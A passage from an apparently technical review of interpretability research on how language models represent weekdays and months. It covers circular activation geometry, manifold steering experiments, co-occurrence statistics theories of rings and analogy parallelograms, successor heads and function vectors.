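This evidence consists of plots. Engels and colleagues did not report how far the phrases moved the days, and they did not try phrases unrelated to time. Their experiment that moved the starting day around the circle also can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate states, because it recorded only the top answer, and both would divide the circle into seven sectors.

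Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied a more detailed case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, by which point the model has worked out the answer. They kept 64 principal components and averaged the activations for each correct answer, giving one point per weekday. Then they connected the seven points in a ring with a cubic spline, a method that joins short curved pieces without corners. The ring passes exactly through the seven averages, but its path between them depends on the spline.

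Wurgaft and colleagues built a second ring from the model's answers. They grouped the questions by correct answer and, within each group, averaged the probability that the model gave to each of the seven days and to all other words combined. Llama puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours, so the seven groups' averages also form a loop in calendar order. They point to a similar pattern in people, who most often name a neighbouring day when they are wrong about what day it is.

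Distances along the ring of activations closely match distances along the ring of answers, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations match them less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53.

To test whether the ring affects behaviour, the team steered the model from each day to every other day in 50 small steps, once along the fitted ring and once along a straight line. Along the ring, probability moved through the days in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave higher probability to words that were not days. Summed over the whole path, the model's answers strayed from the ring of answers by 0.34 when steered along the ring and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09.

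They then ran the experiment in reverse. Starting from a straight line, an optimiser searched for activations that would make the answers follow the ring of answers. It was not told where the fitted ring was. The path it found lay nearer the fitted ring than the straight line did. For weekdays, the path had an $R^2$ of 0.77 and the straight line 0.42, where 1 would mean lying exactly on the ring.

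*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, focuses on control. The activations form seven clusters, which the researchers model with a curve, and a step along the curve moves probability from one day to its neighbour. The curve is the better route for moving a model from Monday to Thursday without producing nonsense on the way.

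### What smooth steering leaves open

The curve's advantage over the straight line comes mostly from days that are far apart. On a regular heptagon of radius 1, the straight line between neighbouring days stays within 0.10 of the circle. For days three apart, the line passes near the centre, up to 0.78 from the circle. So the comparison gives good evidence that the middle of the circle is a bad place for an activation, but little evidence about the points between Monday and Tuesday, where the two routes are almost the same.

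We also can't use the ring of answers to judge whether the points in between are natural. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it through seven averages in the same way, so it too is an interpolation between the days. When steering along one ring produces answers close to the other, the two interpolations agree, but the model may never give such answers without steering.

We should also expect smooth changes so close to the output. Suppose that Monday's logit is 4 higher than Tuesday's at Monday's average and 4 lower at Tuesday's, and that the remaining layers act roughly linearly. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, the difference has fallen to 2, so Monday is about 7 times as likely as Tuesday. Halfway, the two are equally likely. The probabilities would shift just as gradually between two unrelated answers, such as "Friday" and "Paris", as long as no third word became more likely than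 both along the way. A smooth change therefore doesn't show that the model has a concept halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

Another difference between the two steering methods is that the team replaced only the 64 leading components of each prompt's activation on the ring, but the whole activation on the straight line. This should make no difference for weekdays, because 49 activations can vary in at most 48 directions and the 64 components cover them all. It could matter slightly for the 84 questions about months.

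### Seven flat places on the ring

Gupta and colleagues also fitted a ring through seven averages, using the same type of spline so that the results would be comparable. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B. In every ring they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order.

The first test relies on earlier findings that slightly changing an activation a model produces on ordinary text often has little effect on later layers, as if the activation were on a plateau. The effect becomes much larger at the edge of the plateau. If only the seven days are natural states, each should have its own plateau, with steep stretches between them.

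The team used its 20 template sentences with each of the seven days. At layer 2, they moved the activation of the day's token around the ring in equal steps, then measured the effect at the full stop, both at layer 28 and in the model's predictions. The response barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer between layers 3 and 31. Steering at layer 28 instead of layer 2 gave a much smoother response, in line with the results of Wurgaft and colleagues.

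They then mapped the sensitivity across the whole disc, from the centre to 1.6 times the radius of the ring. At each point they estimated the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when any number at layer 2 changes slightly. The size of this matrix had seven minima, one at each day. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

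The table shows the model's sensitivity between the days divided by its sensitivity at the days, for changes in different directions. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
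| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only for movement along the ring. Averaged over all directions, it is 12% in Llama and 30% in Mistral, and it disappears in GPT-2 XL. The seven spokes are therefore a clear pattern in Llama and Mistral, but weak evidence in GPT-2 XL.

A model that answers with the name of a day must choose one of seven, which could produce jumps even if the ring were continuous. Gupta and colleagues chose their sentences to reduce this problem. Day names receive 74% of the probability at the end of the arithmetic questions but only 2% at the full stop of the sentences. The researchers also removed day names from the predictions by setting their logits to minus infinity. This shrank the effect considerably, but the seven peaks remained. The words whose logits rose and fell most regularly around the ring were not day names, and their unembedding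 vectors were no closer to those of the day names than the vectors of random words were.

On the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, steering the starting day at layer 2 again gave jumps, and steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth change. This comparison changes both the layer and whether the ring holds the starting day or the answer. The team could not steer the answer at layer 2 because the model hasn't computed it yet. Steering at the last token did not work before layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that Llama combines the day with the shift.

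We would also expect separate states at layer 2, because the model starts from one fixed vector per word and only two layers have acted on it by then. At that depth, a point halfway between "Monday" and "Tuesday" is close to the vector of a word that doesn't exist. So the jumps show that later layers treat such a point as one day or the other, but they are weaker evidence about whether context could move a day along the ring in later layers. The remaining experiments address that question.

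### Does the position on the ring give the time of day?

If the part of the ring around Monday covered Monday's 24 hours, with midday at Monday's average position, 11 p.m. would lie about 24 degrees from there toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 11 pm on Monday", with 22 different hours and all seven days, and measured the activation at the day's token.

The hour was the largest source of variation in these activations, but its direction was almost perpendicular (88 degrees) to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the hourly averages lay outside that plane. The small remainder shifted the days in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated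 to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days by similar amounts.

A small shift could still matter if later layers used it, so the team tested this. They used 12 unfinished sentences, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", with each of the seven days, and calculated the average hour the model predicted. If the ring held the time, moving Wednesday halfway towards Thursday should make the predicted hour later. At every layer from 2 to 28, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (little more than a minute). Random shifts of the same size, perpendicular to the ring, changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

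The team also calculated the average difference between the activations for "late" and "early" phrases, removed the part that ran along the ring, and steered with what was left. A change of the same size in this direction moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. So the model represents the time of day at the day token and uses it, but in a direction that isn't part of the ring.

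This is strong evidence against Engels and colleagues' reading, at least for Llama. Their plots came from Mistral, and Gupta and colleagues report the time-of-day experiments only for Llama. Mistral probably behaves similarly, but nobody has checked.

### What happens when the text is unsure of the day?

A point between two days could also represent uncertainty about which one is meant. This would fit the gradual shift in probability from one day to the other that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded Llama's activation at the final full stop. The sentences covered all 21 pairs of days in both orders, with five levels of preference, from "always" one day and "never" the other, through an even split, to the reverse.

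As the text became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed near one day's spoke or the other's. If doubt had moved them around the ring, an even split would have put them midway between the two days. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one day. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the distance from the nearest spoke, measured in days around the ring, hardly changed (0.19 against 0.22). When the sentence favoured the other of the two days, 76 to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

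Averaging over all the sentences with an even split would have hidden this, because the average of two clusters falls between them, where there may be no activations at all. The team therefore examined the clusters separately.

Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two clusters overlap too much to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative for Monday and Tuesday. Another weakness is that Gupta and colleagues had to take their reading after the sentence had named both days, and they found that in ordinary text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the day.

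Wurgaft and colleagues found similar evidence in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped the weekday questions by shift, from 1–5 days up to 16–20 days, because the model is less certain about larger shifts. Each group formed its own ring, and the concentric rings together made a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three rings still took the model through the days in order, with more spread-out probabilities on the rings for larger shifts. In this experiment too, a change in certainty moves the activation to a different ring, and its angle can still represent the day.

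### Context moves the whole ring

In the last test, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything else that might fill the gaps. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day, from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane at layer 28 and analysed the other 32,799.

The activations for any one day are scattered around their average by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart, so the activations seem to fill the gaps between days. The words before the day could cause this scatter by rotating the ring, so that "Monday" in some texts lies partway to Tuesday, or by shifting all seven days in the same direction.

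To test whether the scatter came from a push shared by all the days or from a turn of the ring, the team replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with identical words before the day. They then subtracted the average activation of the seven from each version. This removes a shared push but not a turn, which moves each day in a different direction. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and the activations formed seven separate clusters, one on each spoke. The ring's orientation was largely the same from text to text, although its size varied.

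We can write the activation for day $d$ after the context $C$ as

$$x_{C,d} \approx m_C + p_d,$$

where $m_C$ is the average over the seven versions and $p_d$ is the position of the day relative to the centre of the ring. The formula ignores the changes in size. If the context changes from $C$ to $C'$, every day moves by the same vector, $m_{C'} - m_C$, so the change of context is a translation.

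The difference vector from Monday to Tuesday is roughly $p_{\text{Tue}} - p_{\text{Mon}}$ in both a press statement and a shop's opening hours, so the four activations form an approximate parallelogram. The parallelogram model therefore works across contexts. It doesn't work within the week, because the days lie on a ring and the difference vector from Tuesday to Wednesday points in another direction.

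The context moves the centre of the ring, which matters for rotation in a way that Gupta and colleagues don't discuss. From the two scatter figures, this shift is typically about 0.6 of the radius in this plane. Turning every activation by three sevenths of a circle about one fixed centre would turn the shift as well, and the result would miss its target by 1.95 times the shift, or about 1.2 radii, which is more than the distance between neighbouring days. A layer that rotated the ring at this point would need to remove the effect of the context first, or use some part of the activation that the context doesn't move.

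### How far these results reach

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday representations behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They caution that the logits of the day names account for a substantial part of the sensitivity pattern, and that researchers don't yet understand what causes the plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that ordinary text produces. The steep stretches may also depend partly on the spline, since a different curve would pass through different points between the days. The conclusion rests more on the experiments on time, doubt and natural text, which don't depend on the plateaus.

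The natural-text experiment also has a gap. A language model reads from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect the words after it. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday evening", and the excerpts stop before that word. The sentences with clock times avoid this problem by putting the time first, but they are artificial.

As of early October 2026, neither Engels and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Gupta and colleagues thank Engels, his co-author Michaud, and Wurgaft's co-author Thomas Fel for comments on a draft. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues show that steering late in the network works better along a curve through the days than along a straight line. The newer experiments don't contradict that, but they do undermine the further step of treating every point on the curve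 as a value the model can represent.

The results may not carry over to other concepts. Gupta and colleagues did not test the month circle. Weekdays and months also both have few named values, which makes separate states more likely. Dates within a month could in principle fill the gaps on the month circle, since 20 January is closer to February than 2 January is.

A continuous quantity could behave differently from weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a simulated car in a valley, where the car can be at any position along the track. Steering along a curve fitted to the network's activations moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car, which then jumped to its destination. In this network, activations from ordinary runs do occupy the curve between any two positions. Nobody has yet mapped the sensitivity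 of such a curve. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying their tests in language models on colour, which is a continuous concept.

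## Why does training produce circles for some concepts and parallelograms for others?

Both shapes can come from counts of which words appear near each other in the training text. Months that are close in the year appear together more often than months half a year apart, and vectors that reproduce this pattern lie on a circle. If gender affects a word's neighbours in the same way whatever else the word means, the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form a parallelogram. Researchers have proved versions of both results for word vectors, whose training uses only these counts, but the evidence for language models is weaker.

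### From counts to coordinates

Frequent words often appear together by chance, so the useful number compares the real count with chance:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. This score, the pointwise mutual information, is zero when the two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they appear together more often.

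*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, ICML 2026) starts from an earlier result about word vectors like those of Mikolov and colleagues. Training makes the dot product of any two words' vectors roughly match a close approximation of their PMI. The dot products determine how the vectors are arranged, except for rotation and reflection, so the table of approximate PMI values determines the shape.

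Suppose the score of two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, where "translation" means a shift along the calendar, not the addition of a vector. The table of scores is then a circulant matrix, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

Let $c_d$ be the score of two days that are $d$ days apart, with $c_d = c_{-d}$ and subscripts modulo 7. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave that goes round $k$ times a week gives, for day $i$,

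$$\sum_{d=0}^{6} c_d \cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{7} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{7}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{6} c_d\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{7}.$$

The angle-addition formula also produces sine terms, but these cancel because $c_d = c_{-d}$. The result is the same wave, multiplied by its strength $\lambda_k$. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same strength. These waves are the principal components of the day vectors, and in each pair of components day $i$ has the coordinates

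$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{7}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k i}{7}\right).$$

The two waves in each pair have equal strength, so they place the days on a circle rather than an ellipse. Subtracting the average removes the constant wave, $k=0$.

In an invented example, a day scores 4 with itself, 2 with its neighbours, 1 with days two away and 0 with days three away. Monday's row of scores is 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, and the strength of the slowest wave is $4 + 4\cos 51.4° + 2\cos 102.9° = 6.05$.

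| Cycles per week | Strength | Radius of the circle | Turn from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05 | 1.31 | 51.4° |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 102.9° |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.69 | 154.3° |

The slowest wave accounts for 67% of the spread around the average, so a plot of the two leading components shows the days in calendar order. The two smaller circles, where consecutive days skip corners, add ripples in other dimensions. The calendar order depends on the scores. For example, if days three apart appeared together most often, the second circle could be the largest, and the plot would show Monday between Thursday and Friday. The 4 on the diagonal matters less, because changing it shifts all three strengths by the same amount.

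### Months, years and "May"

Karkada and colleagues built the table from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. The scores between months depend mainly on the interval and fall off roughly exponentially. For an exponential fall, the strength of the wave with $n$ cycles a year is approximately

$$\lambda_n \propto \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the scores fall. The strengths always decrease as $n$ grows, so the yearly wave dominates and the months form a circle. In three dimensions the twice-yearly wave bends it into the shape of a potato crisp. The team also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 vectors followed the predicted waves, which is a more demanding test than a ring of twelve points.

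Years don't wrap around, so the same approach gives an open, bent curve. This would explain why the twentieth-century years looked circular to Engels and colleagues and U-shaped to Tiblias and colleagues. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the interval between two years is no longer the only thing that matters.

The researchers found a similar ring of months in the language model Gemma 2 2B, at the end of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The counts don't separate the month "May" from the verb, so its word vector lies off the ring, and the researchers left it out when they computed the components. In Gemma, "May" stays out of place through all the layers if the prompt is just the month. If the prompt is the full sentence, the distortion fades from layer to layer because the model, unlike a fixed word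 vector, can use the context.

The researchers tested months, years and US states, but not weekdays. The theory also gets the absolute sizes of the components wrong. It assumes that no strength is negative, but about half of those in the Wikipedia table are. The relative sizes and the frequencies seem to match.

### The ring without the month counts

The circle of months does not come only from months appearing next to each other. Karkada and colleagues set all the scores between months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table. The eleven months other than "May" still formed a circle in the right order.

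This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the team's model, each word has a favourite time of year and becomes more common around it. Season therefore affects so much of the table that changing 144 entries barely moves the main components. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the ring with the month scores still at zero, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

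This experiment is the strongest evidence that the ring comes from text statistics, because it changes those statistics and tracks the effect on the ring. It covers only word vectors, since the team didn't retrain Gemma on altered text. Weekdays may also have fewer helper words than months, which are associated with weather, sport, harvests and holidays.

### Circles from compression

Language models aren't trained to match a table of scores, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained the ring with a different objective in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress that list, typically to 1,000 numbers or fewer, and reconstruct the original. Each word gets a direction, and the compressed list is the sum of the directions of the words present.

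The best-known account of superposition, from Elhage and colleagues, treats overlap between directions as noise. Training spreads the directions apart, and a nonlinear step filters out the remaining overlap. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that correlated features sometimes merge into one, but they had no general theory for this. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can help when words tend to appear together. For example, "December" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is present. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. If a passage lists all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel, because the months are spread around the whole ring.

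The directions for the months formed a ring in calendar order, and in a second collection of web text the weekdays did too. Sharing directions also keeps the weights small. If each of $d$ words needs its own direction of length about 1, the squared weights add up to about $d$, whereas for a projection onto $m$ shared dimensions they add up to only $m$. Strong compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both favour sharing.

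The ring in this setup disappears as the network gains dimensions. With twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions kept the ring. Between six and ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own perpendicular direction. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, extra dimensions don't remove the ring, because the vectors must match scores that are cyclic. The two objectives differ, and neither is quite the same as predicting the next word. Rings appear in language models of very different sizes, which fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues more easily, but all these models have far more vocabulary entries than dimensions, so compression could still explain the rings.

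### Gender, royalty and parallelograms

Analogies already had a statistical explanation by 2019, when *Analogies Explained* derived linear relationships between word vectors from PMI, with explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler model in which a word is a list of attributes, each either +1 or −1, and each attribute independently affects which words appear near it.

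Suppose that two words of the same gender meet 1.6 times as often as chance and two words of different gender 0.4 times as often, and that the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. Independence means that the factors multiply, so in the logarithm they add. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the gender and royalty of word $i$, the score is

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + 0.69\,a_i a_j + 1.10\,b_i b_j.$$

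The vectors $(0.83\,a_i,\ 1.05\,b_i)$ give exactly these dot products, apart from the constant. If $a_i$ is +1 for female and −1 for male, and $b_i$ is +1 for royal and −1 for non-royal, then "man" is at (−0.83, −1.05), "woman" at (0.83, −1.05), "king" at (−0.83, 1.05) and "queen" at (0.83, 1.05). Going from "man" to "woman" adds the same vector, (1.67, 0), as going from "king" to "queen", so the four words form an exact parallelogram. More attributes would give a box in more dimensions.

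On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies worked better with vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios than from the raw ratios, as the model predicts. Accuracy fell very little when they removed the scores of the word pairs that make up an analogy. The other words with the same attributes support the parallelogram, much as the seasonal words support the ring. The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

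### Where should translation hold?

In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues combine the two models. Each word has a time of year $t_i$ and a list of binary attributes $a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots$, and all of them affect its neighbours independently. The score becomes

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = K(t_i - t_j) + \text{constant} + \sum_r \beta_r a_{ir}a_{jr}.$$

The function $K$ produces circles, and each attribute, with strength $\beta_r$, produces a line perpendicular to the circles. This is a derivation that has not been tested on text.

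We can compute from the table alone whether a relation is a translation. The dot product of the steps from $i$ to $i'$ and from $j$ to $j'$ is

$$M_{i'j'} - M_{i'j} - M_{ij'} + M_{ij},$$

where $M$ holds the scores. For "man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen" this gives 2.77, which is also the squared length of each step, so the steps are identical. In the invented week, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday give 2 − 4 − 1 + 2 = −1, and each has a squared length of 4. Their cosine similarity is −0.25, so over all six dimensions they point slightly against each other.

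The same calculation shows that wrapping around isn't the only obstacle to translation. The earlier proof against a single vector covers cycles, but with exponentially falling scores "ten years after" also fails. For starting years $D$ years apart, with $D$ at least 10, the dot product of the two steps is proportional to

$$e^{-D/\sigma}\left(2 - e^{10/\sigma} - e^{-10/\sigma}\right),$$

which is always negative. A linear formula can still read the year from the vectors, as Karkada and colleagues showed with Wikipedia vectors, so a concept can be linear in that sense although no fixed step moves along it. If the model keeps only the slowest waves, steps that start close together are nearly parallel and a translation works locally.

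The theory therefore predicts translations for relations that change one independent attribute, but not for relations that move along a sequence. If abbreviation is such an attribute, the vector from a month's name to its abbreviation, such as from "January" to "Jan", should be the same for all twelve months. Gupta and colleagues found that a change of context moves all seven weekdays by roughly the same vector. This fits the pattern, although their finding concerns activations, not fixed word vectors.

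### Distances along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study what distances on the shape mean, rather than deriving the shape from text. They assume that each value of a concept has its own point, which moves continuously with the value, and that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their points is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between the values. They prove that the length of any path along the curve is then proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. Straight-line distances needn't be proportional, because the curve can bend.

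They tested this with OpenAI's text embeddings, which are vectors for whole texts. For dates of the year, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance round the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the number of years between two dates fitted badly. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. They chose this scale after the first one failed, so it needs a test on another model. If it holds, recent years are farther apart than older ones, which conflicts with the assumption that only the interval between years matters.

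The theories also differ at very small distances. Under an exponential fall, halving a small gap between two dates halves the squared distance between their vectors, but Modell and colleagues' theory requires it to fall to a quarter. With unlimited dimensions, the exponential would also make the measured length of the curve keep growing as the steps got finer. Keeping only the slowest waves makes the curve smooth, which may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project the embeddings onto a few components before the distances matched.

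They also plotted the weekdays and months from layer 8 of Mistral 7B and found that both loops leave the flat plane, as the faster waves would cause, but they didn't test distances on either loop. If weekdays are seven separate states, the theorem doesn't apply, because no path connects them.

### A circle without a calculation

The months lie on a circle in word vectors, even though word vectors do no calendar arithmetic. A circle in a language model's activations may therefore also only reflect word counts. Llama-3.1-8B has a month circle, but it adds using number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Karkada and colleagues cite this result as an example of a model exploiting Fourier structure, but the model does so with its number circles and not with the month circle.

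Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature represents whether something is there, such as the word "March", and its position relative to other features depends on which ones appear together. A value-coding feature represents a quantity that the model can read off linearly, such as the cosine of an angle. They trained one small network on addition modulo 113 and another to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another. Although the training pairs contained no correlations that could create a shape, the first network formed circles and the second formed a map.

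When the researchers kept only the directions that held these values, accuracy was 94% on addition and 93% on cities, compared with 100% and 98% for the intact networks. Removing those directions reduced accuracy to 3% on addition and 22% on cities. The networks therefore relied on the shapes, which the task had produced.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether a shape matches which features appear together. That doesn't settle the case of months, because neighbouring months appear together in text and are also one step apart in arithmetic. Both explanations can also be true, with text statistics producing the ring and later layers learning to use it, as the interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest they do. The experiments of Tiblias and colleagues separate the two explanations better, because the shape changed with the question while the dates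 in the text stayed the same. Word counts can't explain that change, so it must come from how the model processes the question.

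## Can a single matrix or a single added vector still carry a cyclic relation?

A single matrix can carry a cyclic relation, and some language models contain attention heads that come close to doing this for the relation "the next day". A single added vector can also make a model answer "Monday" when the prompt contains "Sunday", but only if enough layers follow it. The vector selects a task, and the later layers work out the answer. The main evidence for both claims is from 2023, before Engels and colleagues reported the weekday circle.

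### Attention heads that move a word one place on

An attention head multiplies each earlier token's activation by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a weighted sum of the results to the current token's activation. If the head puts all its weight on "Monday", it adds $W x_{\text{Mon}}$. The added vector is different for each day, so the proof against a single translation doesn't apply.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads whose matrix turns a word into the next one in its sequence. They used eight sequences: the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", the letters, the weekdays, the months, and the abbreviations of weekdays and months. For each word, they multiplied the output of the model's first feed-forward layer by the head's matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. A head passed for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other weekday.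 They called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the words.

They found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The heads are rare. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next best, and GPT-2 Large has none. In each of 64 passages of ordinary text with numbered lists, removing the Pythia head's direct contribution lowered the score of the correct next item more than removing any other head's did.

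The test counts Monday as the successor of Sunday and January as the successor of December, but Gould and colleagues don't report these wrap-around cases separately. A head that failed at the end of every cycle would still get six of the seven weekdays and eleven of the twelve months right. Such failures are plausible because the heads have what the team calls a greater-than bias, meaning that, given "third", they favour later words in the sequence over earlier ones. If a head treats Sunday as the last of seven, this bias works against Monday.

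Even a perfect score on weekdays would prove little, because a matrix can map seven points in general position to any seven targets. A head's matrix is more limited than most because it passes its input through a smaller space (128 dimensions in Pythia-1.4B), but seven days need only six dimensions. There is stronger evidence in the fact that one matrix works for most of about 1,000 tokens from eight sequences. The vectors for that many tokens can't all be independent in 128 dimensions, so they must share some structure.

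### Features for the last digit

To find this structure, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 vectors on the head's inputs, mostly number tokens. Numbers that end in the same digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, tended to share their most important vector. The team averaged these vectors over 100 training runs to get ten "mod-10 features", one for each final digit. When they passed only the feature for 3 through the head, the scores rose for numbers ending in 4.

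They also used these features to edit words. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head's top answer "eighth". When the new remainder was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits to a smaller remainder worked much worse, which the team attributes to the greater-than bias. For weekdays and letters, the features could not steer the head at all.

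Weekdays seem to have some connection with numbers. The team trained a linear probe on the numbers from 0 to 500 to predict the remainder after division by 10, then applied it to words from other sequences. It placed Monday to Thursday correctly but missed Friday, Saturday and Sunday. A probe for remainders after division by 7 got no weekday right, and one for division by 12 got eight of the twelve months. So the model doesn't appear to share a seven-step code between numbers and days. However, the team trained these probes only on numbers, so they couldn't detect a weekday circle in directions that numbers don't use.

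The mod-10 features could be the result of an SAE splitting number circles into ten separate features, since numbers with the same last digit share a position on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found such circles in other models, but nobody appears to have checked this explanation for the successor heads.

Gould and colleagues also found a relation that behaves like a translation. They proposed that a word's vector is the sum of one part for its position and one for its sequence, so "February" is "second place" plus "month". If so, the step from "2" to "February" is the same as the step from "3" to "March". They trained two matrices to separate the parts and recombined the parts for 500 new pairs of words, and the result always decoded to the right word. The successor head gave the right next word for 90% of the recombined vectors. For Roman numerals, which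 were not in the training set, accuracy fell to 12.5%, partly because the separated parts still carried traces of the original sequence.

### Estimating a matrix from the model's own response

Researchers can also estimate a matrix that stands in for many layers at once. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for relations such as "plays the instrument". The model starts with a middle-layer activation $s$ for "Miles Davis" and ends with a last-layer activation that gives "trumpet". They approximated everything in between with one affine map,

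$$\text{output} \approx \beta W s + b.$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to $s$, averaged over eight examples. The constant $\beta$ makes up for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

In GPT-J, the map gave the same next word as the full model for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. A pure translation, which adds the average difference between output and $s$, did worse. For the relation between companies and their CEOs, no linear method reached 6%, even though the full model gave many of the correct answers.

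These relations cover facts, common knowledge, stereotypes and word forms, so they aren't a test of calendar relations. For weekdays, the usual eight examples would leave no day to test. But the warning about fitted affine maps applies less strongly here, because the Jacobian comes from the model's response to small changes and the resulting map isn't guaranteed to produce all seven answers. Researchers could estimate it at one day and test it on the other six.

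The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B multiply a number from the starting day by a number from the shift. If the shift is always three, the second number is constant and the product is linear in the first, so one matrix could describe this step for all seven days. Each shift would need its own matrix. But Gupta and colleagues found that later layers respond weakly to small movements along the weekday ring near each day and strongly between days, so a Jacobian estimated at Monday would underestimate the effect of moving to Tuesday. Scaling the matrix by one constant wouldn't fully correct this, because the underestimate is much larger along the ring than in other directions.

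### Adding one vector to set the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used prompts that show a task through ten examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and end with a new word. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 such prompts. Then they scrambled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The heads that did most to restore the correct answer were largely the same across tasks. In GPT-J, the team summed the average outputs of the top ten heads and called the sum the task's function vector.

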